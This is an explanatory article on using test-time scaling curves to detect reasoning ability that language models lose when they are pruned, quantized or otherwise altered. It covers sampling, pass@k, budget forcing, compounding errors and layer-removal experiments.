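# Test-time scaling as a test for hidden capability loss in language models

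## What is test-time scaling, and how can it serve as a test for damage?

Test-time scaling means giving a language model more computation per problem when it is used, without changing the model. The term also covers the resulting gain in accuracy. The extra computation can go into one long stretch of written reasoning or many separate attempts at the same problem. Most researchers who study test-time scaling want to know what the gain is worth in practice. For example, in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the dollar cost of every extra call to see whether cheap models could match an expensive one that answers once.

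The same procedure can also test for damage. Engineers often alter a finished model, usually to make it smaller or cheaper to run and sometimes to make it better at certain tasks. They then compare the altered version (the modified model) with the original (the reference model) on a few standard tests, many of which only require the model to choose a letter. A hidden capability loss is one that these short tests do not detect. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model could lose much of its ability to reason at length when one or two layers were removed, while its scores on knowledge tests held steady. They proposed using test-time scaling to detect such losses.

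### Tokens, sampling and chains of thought

Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The model produces one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each additional token requires another run, so researchers use token counts as a rough measure of computation.

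The software can pick the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these stay the same at T = 1, become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and become about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. When T is close to zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token.

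When a model samples its output, a different token early in a solution can change everything after it. The same model may therefore solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so its ability on that problem is a probability of solving it, between 0 and 1.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. It helps because the model can use what it has already written, such as a subtotal or a list of cases, as input for the next step, so it does not have to do the whole calculation in a single run. Users first got models to reason this way with specially worded prompts. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do it unprompted and at length. Some companies hide the reasoning from users, though OpenAI still counts and bills the hidden tokens as output.

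### Longer reasoning

Sequential scaling lets a single chain of thought run longer. To measure its effect, an experimenter gives the model the same problems under increasing thinking budgets (limits on the number of reasoning tokens) and records its accuracy at each budget.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple way to control the length of a model's reasoning. When the reasoning reaches a chosen limit, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. To make the reasoning longer, the software blocks that marker whenever the model tries to finish and appends the word "Wait". Lengthening the reasoning this way raised the score of the paper's 32-billion-parameter model on a 30-problem mathematics contest from 50% to 57%, a difference of two problems. The gain flattened out after about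 six forced extensions, and blocking the marker too often could push the model into repetitive loops.

Commercial products have had a similar control. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a budget of at least 1,024 tokens, which the model treats as a target and may not use in full. Claude models numbered 4.7 and later do not accept that setting and have an "effort" level instead. An evaluator can vary the effort and count the tokens afterwards, but cannot set a thinking budget in advance.

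A token cap is cruder than a thinking budget. It limits all the tokens in one attempt, and an attempt that reaches it simply stops, often before any answer appears. Such a cut-off is called truncation, and graders normally mark the attempt wrong. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, ran several models under caps from about 1,000 to about 32,000 tokens. These are their results for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, on two sets of competition mathematics:

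| Token cap | MATH-500, % correct | AIME 2025, % correct | Mean tokens used on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 16.0 | 0.0 | 1,024 |
| 4K | 69.2 | 0.0 | 4,096 |
| 8K | 83.0 | 16.7 | 7,722 |
| 16K | 95.2 | 56.7 | 12,568 |
| 32K | 97.8 | 83.3 | 16,183 |

When this model was tested on AIME with a cap of 4,000 tokens, every attempt was cut off, since the mean length in the last column equals the cap. Anyone who tested it only at that cap would have concluded that it could not do the problems at all. A curve like this one therefore combines the benefit of thinking longer with the harm of being cut off. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the rise in budget-forcing curves to the cut-offs.

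Muennighoff and colleagues also proposed summarizing a curve with numbers such as the highest accuracy it reaches and its average slope. The average slope is the mean of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) over all pairs of budgets with b larger than a, where f is the accuracy at a given budget. With the caps in the table as budgets, the slope is about 4.4 percentage points per thousand tokens for MATH-500 and about 3.0 for AIME. These averages don't show that most of the MATH-500 slope comes from the first few thousand tokens, after which that curve is nearly level, while the AIME curve is still climbing at 32K.

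### Many attempts

In parallel sampling, the model makes several independent attempts at each problem. The basic measure, pass@1, is the probability that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, both averaged over the problems. Coverage is the share of problems that the model solves at least once within a stated number of attempts.

To estimate pass@k, one could draw k attempts per problem and check whether any succeeded, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew a larger number n of attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

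pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct attempt, so one minus the fraction is the share that contain at least one.

If a problem has n = 8 attempts, of which c = 2 are correct, then for k = 4 there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of these include neither correct one. The estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.786. For k = 1, the same formula gives 1 − 6/8 = 0.25, the plain success rate.

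Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which here gives 1 − 0.75^4, or 0.684, underestimates pass@k on average. Because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, chance errors in the measured rate raise its average and so lower the average estimate. Their own formula is unbiased because any four of eight independent attempts are statistically equivalent to four new ones.

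Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first model's pass@4 is about 0.94, while the second's is still 0.5.

Temperature also matters, because nearly identical attempts add little to one another. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

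Coverage assumes that someone can recognise the correct attempt. Someone who does not know the answer needs a rule for choosing among the attempts. The most common rule is majority voting, which returns the most frequent final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for sampled chains of thought. If five attempts end in 12, 12, 40, 12 and 7, the vote returns 12. Yang and colleagues point out that voting over only two attempts cannot improve on the first, because any disagreement is a tie. They write final accuracy as coverage multiplied by the share of covered problems on which the selection rule picks a correct attempt.

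The second factor can be small. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model up to 10,000 times per problem on 128 competition mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000, while the best result from voting or a learned scoring model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. A user relying on these methods without an answer key would have missed the correct answer on most of the problems covered. An evaluator looking for damage has the key and can use coverage to test what a model can still produce, though lucky guesses also count as successes.

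Repeated sampling as a measurement comes from code generation, where programs can check answers automatically. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. Brown and colleagues later studied coverage across several model families and kinds of task. When they plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, models from the same family had curves with similar slopes on a given task, but some curves sat further left or right. A sideways shift on this axis means that the weaker model needs a constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts, such as ten times as many, to reach any given level of coverage.

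Additional attempts bring diminishing returns. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once a model has solved the problems that are easy for it, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation. Under any practical budget, the curve levels off.

### How a finished model gets altered

Most language models are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. In mixture-of-experts models, the feed-forward part consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

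- **Pruning** removes pieces of the model. These can be whole layers, some of the feed-forward width, experts, or individual weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The smaller model needs less memory and often less computation per token.
- **Quantization** stores or computes the model's numbers with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can decide whether a model fits on a given machine.
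- **Cache compression** shrinks the KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens that the attention part reads at every step. The cache saves the model from recomputing them, but it grows in proportion to the length of the text, and a long chain of thought can fill the available memory. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, compared methods that hold the cache to a fixed size by discarding tokens that look unimportant. Other methods keep every token at lower precision.
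- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** trains the model further on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more probable. Developers use it to raise accuracy in mathematics and programming. The model stays the same size, and any loss is a side effect of training meant to improve it.

### The tests

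The same few benchmarks recur throughout this field. They cover different subjects, but the length of the answer matters more here, so the table lists them roughly from shortest answers to longest.

| Benchmark | Problems | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School, university and professional questions in 57 subjects | One of four options |
| HellaSwag | Descriptions of everyday events to continue | The most likely continuation |
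| GSM8K | 1,319 grade-school word problems | A short number |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | A number or expression |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | One of four options |
| AIME | 30 contest problems a year | An integer from 0 to 999 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems, with new ones in each release | A working program |

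MMLU and HellaSwag are the typical short benchmarks. The scoring software usually compares the probabilities that the model gives to the available options, so the model doesn't have to write any reasoning. People score above 95% on HellaSwag (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, *HellaSwag*, 2019).

GSM8K and MATH-500 both require worked solutions, which *SPOT* (2026) describes as typically longer for MATH-500. GPQA-Diamond questions require specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning, although the answer format makes the benchmark look short. Experts with doctorates scored 69.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a figure that Muennighoff and colleagues take from OpenAI.

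The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has two 15-problem exams a year, and *ThinkRouter* (2026) notes that it gives no partial credit. A random integer from 0 to 999 is right once in a thousand times on AIME, while a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. But a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. LiveCodeBench grades programs by running them against test cases instead of matching answers.

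Measured answer lengths follow this order. Zeng and colleagues found that Grok 4.20, a reasoning model from xAI, averaged 1,393 tokens on MMLU, 2,208 on MATH-500, 5,951 on GPQA and 8,450 on AIME 2025. Long answers also reach token limits more often. In *DoubtLess* (2026), 13% of ordinary runs on AIME 2025 used up a thinking budget of 32,768 tokens, compared with 2% on LiveCodeBench.

### Comparing whole curves

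A single benchmark score gives a model's accuracy on one set of problems at one amount of computation. The proposed test is to measure the accuracy of both the reference model and the modified model at many amounts of computation, then compare the two curves. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists such curves among the standard tools for judging scaling methods. This test keeps the scaling method fixed and uses the curves to compare models.

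MMLU and AIME differ in subject, difficulty and answer length, so a model that keeps its score on one but fails on the other could have lost any of several abilities. A test-time scaling curve uses the same problems throughout and varies only the computation.

A modified model's curve can depart from the reference curve in four ways. The percentages below are invented, and keep the patterns further apart than real measurements would:

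| Accuracy (%) at a budget of | 1K tokens | 4K | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Lower start | 5 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Flat slope | 20 | 22 | 24 | 24 |
| Lower ceiling | 20 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| Same ceiling at higher cost | 20 | 30 | 55 | 80 |

With a *lower start*, the modified model does worse than the reference model when it has few tokens to reason with, but extra computation makes up the difference. With a *flat slope*, it matches the reference model at first, then gains almost nothing from more tokens. With a *lower ceiling*, it improves with more tokens but levels off at a lower accuracy. In the fourth pattern, it reaches the reference model's full accuracy but needs more tokens to do so.

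No single column is enough to identify the pattern. At 1K tokens, three of the four altered models look undamaged. At 4K, all five scores differ, but the model with the lower ceiling is ahead of two others that later overtake it. At 16K, the lower start is no longer visible, and a model that will never pass 55% has the same score as one that will reach 80% with more tokens. Real curves can also combine patterns, such as a lower start with a lower ceiling.

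For parallel sampling, the horizontal axis shows the number of attempts, and the same patterns apply. A lower start means a lower pass@1, and a lower ceiling means that some problems stay unsolved even after as many attempts as the experimenter can run.

In the last pattern, the modified model can need more tokens in total for two reasons. It may write more tokens per attempt than the reference model on the same problems, which is called token inflation, or it may need more attempts. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, combine the two by finding the smallest number of attempts that reaches a fixed level of coverage and multiplying it by the mean length of an attempt. If a reference model needs 20 attempts of 5,000 tokens and its modified version needs 60 attempts of 4,000, the total rises from 100,000 tokens per problem to 240,000, even though each attempt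 is shorter. If the modified model doesn't reach the target coverage within the budget tried, there is no total to compare, and the result counts as a lower ceiling within that budget.

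## Why can a short benchmark score hold steady while long reasoning fails?

If a modified model matches its reference model on MMLU but falls behind on AIME, it may have become slightly more likely to make an error at each step, and these errors build up only over a long solution. Rounding may also change the model's close decisions while leaving clear-cut ones alone. The short benchmark score may hide changes that cancel out, or it may measure recall, which compression tends to spare. These explanations can all apply to the same model, but some have much stronger evidence than others.

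### Small errors over many steps

Suppose the reference model gets each step of a solution right with probability 0.999, the modified model does so with probability 0.998, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer after n steps is then 0.999^n for the reference model and 0.998^n for the modified model.

| Steps | Reference, % correct | Modified, % correct | Gap in points |
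|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 90.5 | 81.9 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 13.5 | 23.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

A one-point gap at ten steps is easy to miss. At a thousand steps, the reference model solves almost three times as many problems as the damaged one. With even more steps, the gap closes again because both models nearly always fail, so a test can be too short or too long to show the damage.

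*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same model to calculate how long a task can get before the success rate drops to a chosen level, s. If p is the accuracy per step, that length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of one half, this is 693 steps when p is 0.999 and 346 when p is 0.998, so doubling a tiny error rate halves the length of task a language model can manage. The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the language model never corrects itself. The paper's experiments showed that accuracy per step does not stay constant and that models may correct their mistakes.

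Some departures from these assumptions make long solutions worse than the table predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested how well models track a changing state and found that the error per step grew with depth, and that an error at one step made another more likely at the next.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most tokens carry little risk of error, and cites a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If only 90 tokens in a thousand could go wrong, the success rates above would be 91% and 84%, a gap of 8 points instead of 23. The share could well be higher in mathematical reasoning. The paper also argues that majority voting could not work if errors compounded uniformly. This is less convincing because wrong attempts often end in different answers, so the correct answer can win the vote even when most attempts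 fail.

The ability to recover from errors matters most, and researchers study it by inserting an error into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts the continuations into those that bypass the error, those that correct it and those that build on it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models often reached the right answer despite an inserted error, although a model can also do that by ignoring what it has written. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that early mistakes still compounded in models that checked their own work, and that some models reached the correct answer and then abandoned it.

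If both models catch and correct nine in ten of their errors, their success rates over a thousand steps rise to 90.5% and 81.9%. If the modified model catches only eight in ten, its rate falls to 67.0%. In this example, becoming slightly worse at noticing mistakes lowers the success rate more than becoming slightly worse at each step, and a test answered in one pass barely measures the ability to notice mistakes.

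Near-perfect results on short tasks are also weak evidence that accuracy is as high as 0.999. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) selected tasks that models had solved in all three of three attempts, then combined several into one. Accuracy fell on every dataset except two that need little reasoning, and neither truncation nor answer formatting explained the drop. A model that solves a task only 80% of the time still passes a three-attempt check about half the time, so the models were probably less reliable on some of these tasks than the check suggested.

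Further training can change the number of steps a model takes. *Through the Valley* (2025) gave small models 400 arithmetic problems, each needing a fixed number of simple steps. After fine-tuning on 8,000 examples of long reasoning, most of the models wrote far more and got fewer answers right. Fine-tuning on more of the same data gradually restored their accuracy. The paper attributes the drop to compounding errors, and the longer outputs did contain arithmetic mistakes that carried forward. But the fine-tuning may also have contributed to the drop by making individual steps less accurate.

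### Does the gap widen with depth?

If errors compound, a modified model should fall further behind on problems with more steps. In *The Quantization Trap*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by sorting the 1,319 GSM8K problems by the number of arithmetic steps in the reference solution. They ran Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

| Arithmetic steps | Problems | 16-bit, % correct | 8-bit, % correct | 4-bit, % correct | 4-bit gap in points |
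|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 427 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 53.4 | 4.0 |
| 3–4 | 663 | 43.0 | 39.7 | 38.0 | 5.0 |
| 5–6 | 199 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 20.1 | −1.5 |
| 7 or more | 30 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | −6.6 |

Han and colleagues treat the first two rows as direct proof of compounding, emphasising that the relative loss rises from 6.9% to 11.6% of the 16-bit score. Relative loss is the right quantity to check because compounding multiplies each model's success rate by a different factor at each step. But about half of this rise comes from the lower 16-bit score in the second row. If the gap had stayed at 4.0 points, the relative loss would still have risen to 9.3%.

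The rest depends on the gap widening by one point, or about seven problems out of 663, which is smaller than chance variation. The standard error of the widening would be about 1.3 points even in the least noisy case, where every changed answer went from right to wrong. If 15% of answers had changed, in both directions, it would be about 2.4 points. The result is therefore compatible with compounding, a constant loss, and a loss that shrinks as problems get longer.

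The results on longer problems don't support the argument. Han and colleagues attribute the lack of a gap beyond four steps to a floor effect, where the model is reduced to guessing. A floor can hide a difference, as in the 5,000-step row of the earlier table. But GSM8K answers are free-form numbers, so guessing would score close to zero, and a score of 18.6% leaves plenty of room for a weaker model to do worse.

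Larger models showed no consistent loss either. On GSM8K, the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 80.4%, compared with 76.9% for the 16-bit version. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit version scored 91.66% and the 16-bit version 91.89%. The paper predicts that a hidden deficit will persist at any size and appear once the reasoning chains are long enough. This is untested for larger models, because GSM8K problems are short and the paper breaks down results by depth only for Mistral-7B.

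Whether errors compound also depends on how strongly each step reacts to a mistake in an earlier one. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an amplification factor. In the simplest case, each step depends only on the one before and passes on a fixed multiple of its error. If every step also adds one unit of new error, the total never exceeds 10 units when the multiple is 0.9, but passes 1,100 units after 50 steps when it is 1.1. The full version measures how far each output moves when an earlier step changes slightly, multiplies these sensitivities along every path to the final answer, and adds up the results.

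Li and colleagues then fine-tuned small language models to carry out graph algorithms, rounding the weights during training so the models learned to work at low precision. The error per step rose, but on two shortest-path and spanning-tree tasks, training with 1-bit weights reduced the amplification factor 3.6-fold and 5.8-fold compared with full precision, and the final answers improved. Lower precision can therefore make the whole chain more stable even when it makes each step less accurate.

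This result does not directly apply to a model whose weights are rounded after training, since they have had no chance to adapt. The amplification factor also doesn't reliably indicate the actual size of the error, because it is part of a worst-case bound. That bound was about 8 times the measured loss gap for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 100,000 to a million times the gap for small Llama and Gemma models. Still, the factor shows why accuracy per step is not enough to predict how a long chain will end.

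### Close decisions

A model chooses between options by comparing their scores, and quantization changes every score a little. If no score changes by more than ε, the top score can fall by at most ε and any other can rise by at most ε, so the top option stays ahead if its lead is more than 2ε. With ε = 0.1, a lead of 0.3 guarantees the same choice, but with a lead of 0.15 the choice could change.

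In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) showed that the effect of quantization can depend on the task. They used the same kinds of model for classification, where the model picks a label, and retrieval, where it finds the item in a collection that best matches a query. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 3% to 6% of the top classification answers in their main comparison and 14% to 46% of the top results across their retrieval tests.

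The cause was the size of the lead. Training a classifier pushes the correct label away from every other label, but training a retriever separates the right item only from a sample of wrong ones. The median lead was 5.73 times the safe threshold of 2ε in classification and 0.08 times in retrieval. Over 2,118 combinations of model, task and quantization method, a smaller share of top results tended to change when this ratio was higher (rank correlation −0.88).

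Neither task involves written reasoning, but the same principle applies when a model chooses its next token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that for small, random errors in the scores, the chance that the top token changes is roughly the typical error multiplied by how common near-ties are. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that the top token's lead in score over the next token determined where outputs diverged, and the size of the error accumulated inside the model did not. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), which studied rounding differences in a faster way of generating text, the largest lead at any of 296 divergences was 0.375, which makes the top token about 1.45 times as probable as the next.

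A long answer contains many more near-ties between tokens than a single-letter answer. If one token in a thousand is close enough to change, a one-token answer will rarely differ between the two models, but more than 99% of 5,000-token answers will differ somewhere.

That explains why the text diverges, but not why accuracy falls, because many near-ties are between equally good continuations. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that a 3-bit model differed most from its original at tokens that open a new line of reasoning or express hesitation, and barely at all in the calculations. Sampling makes small shifts matter even less. If two tokens have probabilities of 51% and 49%, the reference model already picks each about half the time, so swapping the probabilities changes very little.

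### Changes that cancel

A model's score can stay the same while its answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured "flips", the share of all questions on which the original model was right and the compressed one wrong, or the reverse. A change from one wrong answer to another does not count. They mainly compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with versions quantized in six ways, and also tested three kinds of pruning on fewer models.

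Across seven short benchmarks, most scores stayed within two points of the original, while flips reached 13.6%. The score change is the difference between answers gained and answers lost, and the flip rate is their sum, so the two figures together give both. For one 4-bit method on MMLU, they work out as follows:

| Model | Original accuracy, % | Change in points | Flips, % | Right to wrong, % | Wrong to right, % |
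|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b chat | 47.2 | −1.5 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama2-13b chat | 53.5 | −1.3 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama2-70b chat | 63.2 | −0.8 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Yi-6b chat | 63.0 | −2.1 | 10.9 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Yi-34b chat | 74.9 | −1.6 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

Random damage corrects many answers, even though only one option in four is correct, because the model's top option tends to have a smaller lead when it is wrong. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, that lead averaged 0.758 in probability when the top option was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Quantization therefore changed 13.2% of the wrong answers but only 5.0% of the right ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became correct.

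Answers flipped more often on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its work, than on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. With 8-bit quantization, the base version of the same model lost 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on TriviaQA, but 14.3% of its GSM8K answers flipped, compared with 2.1% on TriviaQA. The GSM8K solutions were longer, but the model was also less confident there, with an accuracy of 55% compared with 82%, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

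The same disturbance could average out on a hard multiple-choice test but cause a net loss in a long calculation, because answers that turn wrong are offset only if enough wrong answers turn right. On MMLU, a quarter to a half of the answers are wrong to begin with. In a long solution with an accuracy of 0.999 per step, only one step in a thousand is. If compression spoils two right steps in a thousand, even repairing every wrong step would offset only half the loss. Flips that do cancel wouldn't make long reasoning fail. If a modified model has lost some facts and gained as many others, a problem that combines five random facts is about as hard for it as before. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by measuring flips step by step.

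Dutta and colleagues describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed. They compared flips with scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. Among the larger models, those with more flips tended to score lower, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fell from 7.43 to 7.02 at 4 bits. But the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 6.52 to 6.81, which they attributed to noise in the grading.

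### Recall and reasoning

Another reason is that most short tests measure factual recall or everyday knowledge, which compression damages less than it damages reasoning. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) evaluates seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets. For each benchmark, it calculates the compressed model's accuracy as a percentage of the original's, then averages these percentages by category. The knowledge category includes MMLU and HellaSwag, and the reasoning category consists of GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

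| Compression method | Llama 3.1 8B: knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B: reasoning | Qwen2.5 7B: knowledge | Qwen2.5 7B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda (half the weights pruned) | 83.7 | 40.2 | 90.4 | 79.2 |
| SparseGPT (half the weights pruned) | 85.5 | 47.5 | 93.4 | 76.5 |
| GPTQ (4-bit weights) | 99.9 | 81.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| AWQ (4-bit weights) | 99.8 | 87.4 | 99.0 | 95.4 |
| Minitron-Depth (half the layers removed, then retrained) | 92.3 | 47.0 | – | – |
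| Low-Rank Clone (smaller model trained to imitate the original) | – | – | 91.9 | 57.3 |

Guessing inflates some of the retention figures for knowledge benchmarks. After Wanda pruning, Llama's MMLU score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, which counts as 66% retention. But guessing alone would score 25%, and the pruned model kept only 43% of the original model's lead over that. On GSM8K, where guessing hardly helps, it kept 25% of the original score. Pruning therefore still hurt reasoning more than knowledge, but the gap is smaller than the table suggests. Guessing also inflates retention on GPQA-Diamond, as von Rad and colleagues acknowledge. The pruned model scored 23.3% on that benchmark, which is below chance but counts as 70% retention.

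Minitron-Depth is a much clearer case. NVIDIA removed half of Llama's layers and trained the rest to imitate the original model. The result scored 60.9% on MMLU, half a point below the original, but its GSM8K score fell from 76.8% to 30.0%. Small errors adding up over a few arithmetic steps cannot explain a loss this large. Even over eight steps, about the most that a GSM8K problem requires, each step would need to become 11% less likely to succeed. A short test of single arithmetic reasoning steps could detect that, but MMLU mostly tests other things.

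The abilities a pruned model keeps also depend on how engineers choose which weights to remove. They usually run ordinary web text through the model to determine which weights matter. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems instead, a pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55%, while its knowledge scores changed little. They suggest that researchers have in effect tuned their pruning methods to the knowledge benchmarks they report. The same change of sample text did not significantly help quantized models.

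Task scores also did not predict some other kinds of damage. Across 17 combinations of model and method, retained performance correlated strongly with truthfulness, robustness and ethics (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90), but not significantly with safety (−0.04), fairness (0.36) or privacy (0.33). A moderate correlation with fairness or privacy could have gone undetected in such a small sample, but the correlation with safety was near zero.

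Even without compression, models that recall facts about equally well can differ widely in how well they reason with them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) compared three models that recalled individual facts about dates with 88% to 90% accuracy. On questions that combined two such facts, their failure rates were 0%, 12% and 47%. Because the models were trained separately, we can't tell from this comparison what any one change does to a model. But the gap of up to 47 points appeared after only two reasoning steps, far too few for tiny errors to build up.

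## What happens to long reasoning when parts of a model are removed?

Removing two of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, removes about 5.5% of its weights. This cuts the share of AIME 2024 problems the model solves from more than half to about one in eight, while its MMLU score declines only gradually as layers are removed. Removing the same number of individual weights from across the model leaves its AIME score nearly unchanged, so the damage depends more on which weights are removed than on how many.

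### Removing whole layers

Wang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a 28-layer model that Muennighoff and colleagues had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions. They took up to three layers from the first and up to two from the second, using three methods that involve no retraining:

- **ShortGPT** ranks layers by a score called Block Influence, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vector that enters a layer and the vector that leaves it, taken over many tokens. If a layer hardly turns the vector, the similarity is close to 1, the score is close to 0, and the layer goes first. (An appendix to the paper gives this rule backwards, but the main text has it right.)
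- **Reverse-order removal** works backwards from the second-to-last layer and keeps the last one.
- **LaCo** merges neighbouring layers. It keeps one layer's weights and adds to them the difference between each absorbed layer's weights and its own.

ShortGPT's ranking of layers depends on the text run through the model. Using passages from books, ShortGPT removed layers 20, 17 and 21 of Qwen3-8B, in that order, but it would have removed layers 2, 3 and 1 first if the text had been competition mathematics.

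Wang and colleagues tested the pruned models on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024 with thinking budgets from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and averaged three runs with different random seeds. They plotted the curves without listing the values. Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling*, repeated the ShortGPT part with the same models and budgets and did list them. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, as percentages of correct answers:

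| Thinking budget | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, reference | 44.6 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, one layer removed | 39.9 | 42.3 | 45.5 | 49.8 | 54.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, two layers removed | 38.4 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 42.1 |
| AIME 2024, reference | 43.3 | 48.9 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 57.8 |
| AIME 2024, one layer removed | 37.8 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 28.9 | 41.1 |
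| AIME 2024, two layers removed | 10.0 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

The GPQA-Diamond results are the best evidence for using test-time scaling as a test for damage. With one layer removed, the model starts about five points below the reference model but gains as much from extra thinking, about 14 points. With two layers removed, it gains less than four points, and its gap to the reference model grows from 6 points to 17. Testing only at 512 tokens would have shown little difference between removing one layer and removing two.

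On AIME, the model with two layers removed scores 33 points below the reference at the smallest thinking budget, so a single AIME score would have been enough to reveal the damage. The reference curve is flat up to 4,096 tokens, so it is a poor baseline for measuring lost scaling. A model that solves 43% of AIME problems with only 512 thinking tokens is probably still reasoning in its answer, after the thinking section ends.

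Wang and colleagues write that AIME accuracy collapses when a single layer is removed. But they also report that Qwen3-8B largely kept its sequential scaling after this removal and came close to the reference model or slightly passed it on GPQA-Diamond. The second description fits their table better. The smaller s1.1-7B was more fragile. In Monjur and colleagues' tests, its GPQA-Diamond score across the budgets rose from 34.5% to 39.1% before pruning and from 31.5% to 33.0% with one layer removed, but fell from 32.0% to 30.1% with two removed.

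Parallel sampling held up somewhat better. When Wang and colleagues drew up to 32 attempts per AIME problem from Qwen3-8B, the pruned versions still gained from extra attempts, but they scored lower than the original model at both ends of that range. With two or more layers removed, 32 attempts did not come close to closing the gap. That is a small number for judging whether a model has lost an ability entirely. By comparison, Song and Zheng drew up to 2,048 attempts per problem from models with pruned experts or feed-forward layers.

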